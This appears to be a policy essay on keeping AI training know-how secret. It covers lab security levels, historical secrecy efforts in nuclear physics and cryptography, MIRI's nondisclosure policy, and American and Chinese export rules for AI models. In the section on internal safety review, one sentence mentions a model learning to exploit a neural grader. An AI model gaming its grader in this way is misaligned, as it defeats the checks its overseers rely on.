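|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Very little beyond ordinary security |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it |
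| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Formal compartments, and monitoring of staff for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated networks, and reviews of what staff publish |
| 5 | The strongest states in their most important operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, and nobody belongs to two of the most sensitive compartments |

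The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, which resemble good practice in any technology company. The top two might require government help, and some of the buildings and staff checks take years to arrange. Even then, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim only that the fifth level could "plausibly" stop most top-priority operations. Experts with an intelligence background thought elaborate physical protection was essential against states, while some from ordinary computer security doubted it was worth the money.

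Compartmentalisation is central at every level above the first, because a laboratory can't lock all of its know-how in one place. A simple calculation shows the benefit. Say that 100 employees know a complete training recipe, and that each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year:

chance that the whole recipe leaks = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Now divide the recipe into four parts, each known to 25 of the 100. The chance that a particular part leaks is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. The whole recipe leaks only if all four parts do:

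chance that the whole recipe leaks = 0.22⁴ ≈ 0.2%

The 1% is an invented figure, and real leaks aren't independent, since one hacker might get into several teams' files at once. Dividing the work also doesn't reduce the chance that something leaks, which remains 63%. If most of the value lies in one short idea, one part will contain all of it. Compartments therefore protect a long recipe, which a rival needs in full, much better than they protect something like the attention mechanism.

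### The cost to research and to safety

Dividing people up also keeps them from learning from one another. AI researchers often need to combine work on data, architecture and training, but under the strictest rules nobody could work on more than one of the most sensitive areas. At level 4, a laboratory would also have to give up AI coding assistants that don't run locally, which could slow down all its programmers. Experts who wanted strong security and those who stressed its drawbacks mostly agreed that it was needed and would be very disruptive. They disagreed about whether protecting particular insights was worth the disruption.

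That trade-off gets worse over time. Suppose a laboratory's new rules keep its methods from rivals for an extra 2.5 months but slow its own research by 20%. The laboratory gains the 2.5 months only once, but it loses 2.4 months of progress every year. If its rivals do their own research at an unchanged pace, it will be worse off soon after the first year ends. It does better against rivals that depend on copying it, since they slow down when it does. Strict secrecy therefore makes more sense for a short period or a few important methods than for everything a laboratory knows.

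Strict secrecy may also drive good researchers away. Researchers build their reputations largely on published work, and during the GPT-3 period most developers of large models published their training settings even when they kept their weights and code private. They probably published these settings partly to attract researchers. A laboratory at level 4 would review employees' social media, ask them to report certain relationships and restrict their foreign travel. Some researchers will accept this for higher pay or out of concern about misuse, but a competitor with looser rules can recruit the others and gain what they already know.

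Compartments also make internal safety review harder, because someone checking a model for hidden faults needs to know how it learned. A reviewer who didn't know that a neural network had graded the model's reasoning, for example, wouldn't know to check whether the model had learned to exploit that grader. The laboratory could exempt its reviewers from the compartments, but that would make the whole recipe more likely to leak. In the calculation above, adding five reviewers who know all four parts raises the chance of such a leak from 0.2% to about 5%.

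That may well be worth accepting. But a laboratory that withholds a method because it is dangerous particularly needs people who understand the method well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards, although whistleblowers can report only what they see within their own compartments.

### Publishing later, or not at all

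Delaying a paper is easier than reorganising a laboratory. OpenAI, for example, held back its GPT-3 paper for some months in 2020. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff told the newspaper about a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and said that authors often had to persuade several colleagues before they could release a paper. Google DeepMind has nonetheless continued to publish research.

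If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, keeping every method secret for six months would give a laboratory the same advantage as about 68% more compute (2^(6/8) ≈ 1.68). Withholding only selected papers for that long would help much less. Rivals also learn through the other channels, and they may find the same method themselves.

An embargo works best if nobody else publishes the same idea first. Laboratories with less to protect may want to publish to attract attention, to recruit researchers or because they believe in open research. OpenAI kept the details of o1's training secret, but DeepSeek published a working method for training reasoning models about four months after o1's release.

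## What did earlier restrictions on scientific knowledge achieve?

In 1939, a group of physicists wanted to keep research on nuclear fission from Nazi Germany, but a French laboratory undercut their secrecy, much as DeepSeek later undercut OpenAI's. Such cases are the nearest thing to evidence of what withholding AI know-how might achieve. The questions for each case are what people withheld, from whom and for how long, and whether the secrecy changed the technology's design, when it arrived or who built it.

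### The physicists' embargo

A uranium atom that absorbs a neutron can split, releasing energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons split enough other atoms, they start a chain reaction, which could drive a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, had worried about such a reaction since the early 1930s. In 1939 he asked colleagues outside the dictatorships to withhold from publication their measurements of the neutrons released by splitting uranium. They would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, and friendly laboratories would exchange manuscripts.

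Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, thinks the plan came "within an inch of success". Several American laboratories and leading British physicists agreed to help. But in April Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. The team also needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and a news release had misled it into thinking that Americans had already announced the main result. It published its estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

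Szilard had more success after war broke out in Europe. At Columbia University, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson were using four tons of graphite, a form of carbon, to measure how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret.

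In June another physicist, Gregory Breit, began persuading journal editors to show him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee was deciding what American journals could publish about fission, without a government order. The graphite work stayed secret for just over five years, until the government described it in August 1945 in its official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

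In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured German graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. German physicists turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war by leading the Germans to take a different approach.

### Coke from Pennsylvania

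Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) doubt that a better measurement would have helped Germany much. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, they recalculated the wartime results with modern data. The figures below measure, in millibarns, how likely an atom is to absorb a neutron, so lower is better for a moderator.

| Material | Wartime figure | With modern data |
|---|---|---|
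| Pure carbon, predicted by Werner Heisenberg for the German army, 1939 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon, measured in secret by Fermi and Anderson, 1940 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| German graphite, measured by Bothe and Jensen, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Purified American graphite, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Fermi's secret figure matched the one Heisenberg had already calculated. Fermi also seems to have been lucky, as Park and colleagues think errors in the experiment hid the effect of impurities in his graphite. When American physicists repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9 for pure carbon.

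The German graphite really was less pure. Pure carbon accounts for 3.2 millibarns of each measurement, which leaves 4.5 for the impurities in the German graphite and 0.9 for those in the purified American graphite. The main impurity was boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. American physicists got purer graphite largely because an oil company in Pennsylvania happened to produce unusually clean petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, and because the government gave their orders priority. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and didn't have enough coke of any kind for its steelworks.

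The Germans also found the boron without Fermi's help. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, reported it in April 1941, three months after Bothe's measurement. The German army knew of Hanle's finding when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. Fermi's figure might have persuaded the army to try harder in 1940, when the war was going well and coke was slightly less scarce. But it seems more likely that shortages would have led the Germans to heavy water anyway, and that American secrecy only reinforced their choice.

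German secrecy may have done as much damage. The army passed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never heard directly that Hanle had found boron in the same graphite. American secrecy also kept Fermi's figure from friendly scientists in Britain, who regarded carbon as an unlikely moderator, partly under the influence of French physicists who had fled to England. Weart thinks the figure could have redirected the British too.

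A laboratory that suddenly stops publishing on a promising subject reveals to its rivals that the subject is worth investigating. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing in journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies had already reported on British work, so his letter may not have been decisive.

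A rival could quickly arrive at a similar idea, as happened with another paper that Szilard helped to suppress. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent him an article predicting that reactors could make a new material for bombs, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. In July the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker described a closely related idea in a report of his own. The secret had lasted about two months, but the Germans couldn't use the idea because they had no working reactor.

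### Three physicists and a library

By the 1960s the American government had kept the design of nuclear weapons secret for almost twenty years. In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, in California, began testing how much protection this gave. It asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon powerful enough to matter militarily. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use only unclassified publications, along with computers and other unclassified support from the laboratory. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

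The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because it wanted to know what an unspecified next country could do. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American documents, reports that the designers finished after about three person-years of work. Dobson recalled that a veteran weapons designer, James Frank, then told them their bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

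Lack of access to official secrets therefore added at most three person-years to a capable team's work, which is very little compared with the rest of a weapons programme. The laboratory estimated that a country would have had to spend about $60 million on plants to produce the nuclear material and employ several hundred people to run them. If "several hundred" means 300, those plants would use as much labour in less than four days as the whole design took.

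However, Frank put the three physicists in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. They had an excellent library and found what they thought might be security leaks, both at the laboratory and in published work. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers had not known.

Nobody built the weapon, so the experiment couldn't test whether a new country could manufacture the parts and find and correct its mistakes. The designers were confident that their bomb would work without a test explosion, but they learned they were right only when people with access to the secrets told them. A real government relying on library research would have nobody to ask, and it would also need the nuclear material, which the National Security Archive regards as the greatest barrier to the spread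 of these weapons.

### Skill that dies out

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1995 paper by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, seems at first to contradict the Livermore result. The weapons designers they interviewed said they relied on judgement developed over years of designs and tests alongside older colleagues. Computer programs helped, but the designers had to know when to trust them. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that much of this skill would disappear if everyone stopped designing weapons and no successors learned the work. A country could still make nuclear weapons later, but it would have to reinvent part of the craft.

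They also drew on the history of national programmes. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of an American bomb, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, but neither country built its first bomb faster than the Americans had. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both countries had to build plants to make nuclear material, which would have taken years even if their designers had known everything.

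A later case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi more directly. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that weapons engineers had struggled to remake a material used in an ageing warhead. Their predecessors had kept few records of how they made it, and nearly all the experienced staff had retired or left. The original makers, like Collins's laser builders, had succeeded without knowing exactly why. The engineers eventually discovered that the original material had depended on an impurity that their own cleaner process removed.

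The two findings are compatible, because three people can work out a credible design from a library while a weapons programme still depends on skills that aren't written down. Frank himself thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to pass on. Tacit skill fades when people stop practising, but secrecy doesn't stop them from practising. If AI developers halted their work for twenty years, they would probably lose some of their know-how, but if they carried on in secret, they would keep their skills and train new people.

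### Cryptography outside the agencies

Cryptography, the science of codes, is closer to AI in some ways, because companies wanted to sell it and anyone with a computer could use it. Until the 1970s, most Western cryptographers worked for intelligence agencies such as America's National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ. Several of their secret discoveries later became public, so researchers can measure how long outsiders took to make the same discoveries.

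| What insiders withheld | Who had it first | Outsiders who published it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of encrypting a message without first sharing a secret key | James Ellis, GCHQ, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| A practical method for doing this | Clifford Cocks, GCHQ, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by comparing pairs of related messages | IBM, 1974, and the NSA before it | Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, 1990 | 16 years |

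GCHQ did not reveal its part until 1997. The outsiders had arrived at essentially the same mathematics, so secrecy didn't change the design, though it may have changed who built the industry. The three academics founded an American company that sold the method, which came to be used to protect purchases on the web. During the years of secrecy, Cocks could not tell anyone outside the agencies that he had found it first.

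IBM's researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking ciphers, while developing a cipher that became an American government standard, and they strengthened the cipher against it. The NSA asked them not to explain this because the technique could break other ciphers, and it stayed secret for 16 years. Users got better protection without knowing why, while some outside experts suspected that the agency had tampered with the cipher to weaken it. The technique probably stayed secret for so long because few outsiders worked on such problems in the 1970s, and because studying a cipher that resists an attack gives little hint that the attack exists.

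As academic research on encryption grew, officials tried to control it. In 1978 the government ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep secret an encryption device he had tried to patent. It withdrew the order within months, after protests. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily show papers to the NSA before publication, though they could ignore its advice. Many cooperated, but anyone who saw a paper could still release it. In 1989 Xerox agreed to the NSA's request not to publish Ralph Merkle's designs for fast new ciphers. Somebody gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

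Export controls lasted longer. In the 1990s American companies could sell strong encryption at home, but the versions they exported were generally limited to 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles that number, so there were about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible 128-bit keys, the length used in the American version of Netscape's web browser. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations to break a message protected by the export version in eight days.

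American export controls on encryption did little to stop the knowledge from spreading. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, and copies soon turned up abroad. Investigators spent three years considering whether he had broken the export rules, then closed the case without charging him. His supporters also printed the program's source code as a book, because the rules treated printed books differently from software. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government removed most of the restrictions in 2000, after several years of lawsuits, pressure from companies and foreign competition.

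The controls did change products, though. For several years many people outside the United States used weaker encryption than the published science allowed, because it came with their software. That may have been very useful to the NSA, but the records that would show how useful are secret. The weaker encryption also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

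### MIRI keeps its research to itself

In November 2018 MIRI, a nonprofit that had worked on the dangers of advanced AI long before most laboratories did, stopped publishing most of its research. It was looking for new foundations for AI systems that people could understand and direct, as an alternative to other developers' training methods. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) explains that the organisation would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety.

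MIRI's main worry was that nobody could tell in advance whether an idea about safety would also make AI more capable. It gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation, and inventing it doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory doesn't by itself recognise cats in pictures, but it was central to discovering the methods that do. MIRI would want to spread its ideas as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but publishing them might bring dangerous systems closer if they were like probability theory. It thought finding out which they were could take years.

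MIRI also expected secrecy to speed up its own work. Its researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. They could also spend less time explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders. But MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and persuade donors, and it called these drawbacks substantial. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision would at least provide data on what happens when a research group keeps its work secret (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

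There turned out to be little data. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Nate Soares, the executive director, was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He did not mention secrecy as a cause. Outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, or they might have shown no interest, as MIRI had expected.

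It is just as hard to tell whether the policy prevented any harm. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that underlies today's models. Those models improved enormously without MIRI's unpublished ideas, which suggests that nothing it withheld was essential to recent progress. The ideas might still have been useful to other developers, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing them. Even MIRI might not know, since its reason for secrecy was that the consequences of such ideas are hard to foresee.

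MIRI has since moved away from the approach that the policy was meant to protect. It now puts policy work and public communication ahead of research because it thinks work on making AI safe is very unlikely to succeed in time (Bourgon, 2024, *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*). It wants governments to agree to stop progress towards AI that is smarter than people.

### Where the analogies hold

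Szilard needed agreement from a small number of laboratories, most of whose leaders feared the same enemy, and his first attempt still failed. Frontier AI know-how is spread across many companies in rival countries, and they have no common enemy to keep it from. But one AI company can keep its staff quiet more easily than Szilard could persuade his colleagues. He once suggested paying young physicists extra to make up for the papers they couldn't publish. AI companies already pay their researchers very well, and the companies profit from the secrets. Because of that profit, they have little interest in a pact that would also stop them from using what they withhold, whereas Breit's committee could delay a paper without hurting anyone's sales.

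The nuclear cases also differ because a bomb needs material that very few people can make. When secrecy about design failed, as it did at Livermore, the need for this material was still a barrier. The need for advanced chips could partly serve the same purpose for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, treats controls on specialised chips as a way to enforce a long halt to dangerous AI development, but leaves the protection of algorithmic secrets for further research.

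Chips are a weaker barrier than nuclear material. Companies sell them in large numbers for ordinary purposes and rent them out over the internet. Better methods also reduce how many chips a developer needs. If that number halves every eight months, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 1,250 in two years, over the same training time. The Livermore design, by contrast, did not make nuclear material easier to obtain. A government that relies on chip controls therefore has more reason to worry about know-how leaking than nuclear powers had by the 1960s.

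Cryptography is a better guide for ideas that need little equipment to test. Outsiders with little more than mathematics and ordinary computers caught up with GCHQ in four to six years, even though few people were working on the subject. Eight chips would have been enough to develop about half of the AI innovations that Barnett studied, and far more people are now looking for new ones, so secrets of this kind will probably not last as long. Results that only a very large experiment can provide, such as whether a technique still helps in the biggest models, are more like Fermi's measurement. Heisenberg could calculate the same number, but he needed several tons of very pure graphite to be sure of it.

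## What can governments restrict, and on whom?

Legislators wrote most secrecy laws for nuclear weapons, patents and goods that cross borders, long before anyone trained a large language model. Whether such a law covers a new training method depends on who paid for the research, whom the inventor tells, and whether the inventor plans to publish. In 2026, officials in the United States and China both moved to extend export controls to AI models, but they defined exports differently.

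### Secrecy orders in American law

When an American official classifies information, only people with a security clearance may see it. But under President Obama's 2009 executive order, officials can classify only what the government owns or controls, or what somebody produces for it. They can't classify a training recipe that a company develops with its own money. The government could pay for the research instead, for example through a military contract, but the company would have to agree. It would then need staff with clearances, which normally go only to US citizens.

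Nuclear weapons are an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, rewritten in 1954, all data on how to design, make or use an atomic weapon, whoever produced them, are secret until the government decides otherwise. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because nobody has to classify it. By this logic, the bomb that physicists at Livermore designed from library books was secret as soon as they wrote the design down. Anyone who passes on such data to injure the United States can go to prison for life.

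Congress has not passed a born-secret law for AI, and it would have trouble drafting one. A bomb design has very few uses and hardly anyone comes up with one by accident, whereas most AI methods are general-purpose and many students and engineers try out new ones every week. Some of them would break the law without knowing it.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventors. Defence agencies can inspect patent applications, and if they think publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep it secret. The order lasts a year, but the agencies can keep renewing it. An inventor who disobeys risks a fine of $10,000 and two years in prison. Those who obey can claim compensation. More than 5,000 of these orders are in force, most of them renewals. The Patent Office issued one in 1978 for George Davida's encryption device.

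A company can avoid all this by not applying for a patent, and AI companies mostly protect their training methods as trade secrets. Google did apply for a patent on the transformer a few weeks before it published the design in June 2017, so officials had a brief chance to suppress one of the most important ideas in AI. But Google's researchers presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages, and officials would have needed unusual foresight to see it as a threat to national security.

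### Deemed exports and the research exemption

Export law covers private knowledge that nobody has classified or tried to patent. A company needs a licence to send certain technologies to certain countries. Under the deemed-export rule, a chipmaker in California may also need one to teach a manufacturing process to a Chinese engineer in its own office.

The rule applies only if the technology matches an entry on the Commerce Department's control list or officials send the company a specific order, as they did to Anthropic in June 2026. The list has long included chips and the methods for making them. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, recounts that the Biden administration added the weights of the largest closed models in January 2025, using a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May. General methods for training language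 models had no comparable entry. Unless the government adds one, an American laboratory can usually teach its training methods to foreign staff without a licence.

The rules don't cover published information, which includes papers, talks at open conferences, code that anyone can download, and even manuscripts submitted to a journal. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. A university group that plans to publish a training method can therefore teach it to a Chinese doctoral student straight away, but a company that plans to keep the same method secret can't use this exemption to teach it to a Chinese employee.

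The policy behind the exemption is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985 after several years of argument about what Soviet scientists were learning from American universities. It commits the government to leaving fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over government-funded research, officials are supposed to classify it. President George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, when worries about terrorism were high. But it is a presidential policy, so another president could revoke it.

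Under export law, a company might need a licence to tell one foreign engineer about a method, but not to publish the method for every engineer in the world. Publication is exempt because refusing one foreigner something that everyone else can read achieves nothing. Export law can therefore help a developer keep a method secret, but it can do very little to stop a developer from publishing it.

### Two attempts to stop publication

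The US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially reluctant to forbid publication in advance. But in 1979 the Department of Energy persuaded a federal court in Wisconsin to block an article that *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, was about to print. Its author, the freelance journalist Howard Morland, had used public sources and conversations with scientists to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb operates. The department argued that the article contained born-secret data.

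In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted the government's request to stop the article. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would violate the magazine's freedom of speech, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war.

His order lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter disclosed much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article. Because the case was dropped, no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule can bind people who never had access to official secrets. A government trying to suppress an AI paper would have an even weaker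 case, since it would have no equivalent statute and would find it harder to show what disaster the paper might cause.

In the other case, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program along with a paper that explained it. Officials told him in 1993 that he would need the kind of licence required for exporting weapons, and in 1995 he sued. In 1999, two of three appeal judges sided with him in *Bernstein v. United States*. They reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadlines and offered no prompt way to challenge a refusal.

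*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The full appeals court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution gives source code some protection. It is uncertain whether that protection would extend to model weights. A judge might treat a file of weights more like a machine than an essay, because people can't learn from reading billions of numbers the way they can from reading source code.

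Morland and Bernstein both wanted to publish their work. A company that sells an unpublished recipe to one foreign customer has a much weaker free-speech claim. American constitutional law, like the research exemption, therefore gives the most protection to developers who publish.

### Announcement No. 48

China's government has listed AI know-how in more detail than the American government has, though most of the new list is still a draft. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the ministries would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the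 other 17.

According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the proposed bans cover AI that could attack critical infrastructure or defence systems by writing malicious code and repeatedly altering it to avoid detection. They also cover high-performance agents for such sensitive settings, and models trained on what China calls "core data". The proposed licences cover AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, some chip designs, and methods for connecting and scheduling more than 10,000 AI chips, which are close to the material Linwei Ding took from Google.

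The entry that matters most for AGI covers the "core technology" of large models. ChinaTalk's reading of the draft is that this means the weights, important copies saved during training, the underlying source code, the architecture, and techniques for optimising training or speeding up answers. A developer would need a licence to export any of these if the model passes at least one of three thresholds:

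- Training it took 10²⁶ FLOP or more.
- It has 2 trillion weights or more.
- It is among the top ten in the world in public evaluations of its overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models had passed the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The difference comes largely from designs that use only part of the network for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion weights and uses 95 billion at a time. If Alibaba had trained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, the usual estimate of training compute would be:

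6 × 95 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than a tenth of the first threshold, which Alibaba would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach. A rule based only on compute would therefore miss some of China's most capable models.

A developer could avoid the second threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights. Few seem likely to do this, since Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The third threshold is harder to avoid because it is vague. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and rankings often disagree. A modest model could qualify just by being very popular or very efficient to train.

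All three thresholds identify know-how by the model it is used in. Officials only have to check whether the developer used a training technique in a model above the threshold, which is much easier than judging how important the technique is. But a technique tested only on small models would apparently need no licence, even if it later turned out to be essential for large ones.

Another entry covers models trained on "important data", a category of sensitive information one step below core data. Exporting such a model would require a licence even if the data stayed in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a developer can avoid the licence requirement under this entry if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the model meets other conditions, such as not reproducing those data in its answers. In a training set the size of V3's, 0.1% would still be 14.8 billion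 tokens.

### What leaves China, and what is already public

The Commerce Ministry explained the draft in a Q&A reproduced by IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Foreign customers who use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface receive only its answers, so the developer wouldn't need a licence. The ministry also exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a customer's own device, though it doesn't say how small they must be.

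Installing the full model abroad would count as an export. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that this is true even if the developer keeps the intellectual property, because the customer can still run the model independently. If the developer installs the model in its own datacentre abroad, the ministry would offer an "automatic licence", allowing the export almost as soon as the developer files the paperwork.

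In June the US Commerce Department treated foreigners' remote use of Anthropic's models as an export. China's ministry proposes not to treat remote use as an export, perhaps because Chinese companies want foreign customers. The Chinese approach is better suited to protecting know-how, though a rival could still learn something by training its own model on the answers. The American approach made more sense for officials worried about what foreign users might do with the models.

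The Chinese controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. This exclusion applies to every AI entry, including the bans. Releasing a restricted technology as open source when it is not yet public would still count as an export, but would qualify for an automatic licence. Developers could therefore keep releasing open-weight models, although the government would get notice of each release and a chance to object. In its answers, the ministry doesn't explain whether scientists would have to file anything before first publishing a restricted technique in a paper.

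ChinaTalk notes that the draft rules give companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final, because anything public by then would be exempt. If many companies do this, the draft will speed up the spread of the know-how it is meant to control.

### What was already in force

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the proposed list has had to register the export with the ministry first. This applies when an owner sells the technology abroad, licenses its use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. It also applies to exports already under way on that date. For example, a company that had agreed in September to license a model's weights to a German customer, but still had files to deliver, would have to register if the model exceeded one of the thresholds.

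Registration isn't a licence, and it doesn't mean the export is banned. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with a temporary register like this, and thinks officials are collecting information to help them decide what to control. The form also covers exports without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases and to code that a company shares with its foreign offices.

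Since 2020 the catalogue has also required licences for two AI technologies, one of them the kind of personalised recommendation that TikTok uses, as Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* explains. Officials added them after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. A separate export-control law covers military items and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. It applies when Chinese citizens or organisations supply such items to foreigners, as well as when the items leave the country. The rule on supplying foreigners resembles the American deemed-export rule. Announcement No. 48 is not part of this export-control law.

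The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper Global Times, still described the controls as proposed. Two law firms' notes from early December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), did the same. The new bans and licence requirements had therefore probably not become law by then, while the duty to register remained in force.

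### How much the developer decides

The table shows how the treatment of one piece of know-how depends on what its developer does with it. The Chinese column describes the draft.

| What the developer does | American export rules | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Releases it to everyone | Outside the rules | Automatic licence for the open-source release; outside the rules afterwards |
| Teaches it, unpublished, to a foreign employee at home | Licence needed if the control list or an order covers it | Unclear, since the test is whether technology leaves China |
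| Sends it to one foreign customer | Licence needed if the control list or an order covers it | Licence needed if it belongs to a model above a threshold |
| Sells answers from a model that uses it | Normally outside the rules, but the June 2026 order covered such access | Outside the rules |

If DeepSeek had been an American company, it could still have published R1's method without asking the Commerce Department for permission. The details of o1 that OpenAI withheld, however, remained subject to export law. In both cases, the developer's decision affected who learned the method much more than any export rule did.

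A government can still influence that decision. It can attach conditions to research grants, offer a contract in return for secrecy or simply ask, as officials did with cryptographers. China's automatic licence would also add some pressure, because a company that has to notify the ministry before a release knows that officials are watching. It may hold back a model they might dislike, even if they have never refused a licence.

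### The reversed sale of Manus

A company can also take know-how abroad by relocating. Manus, a Chinese start-up that made an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer), had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The agent ran largely on other companies' models, including Claude, so Meta was paying in large part for the team's skill in making agents work.

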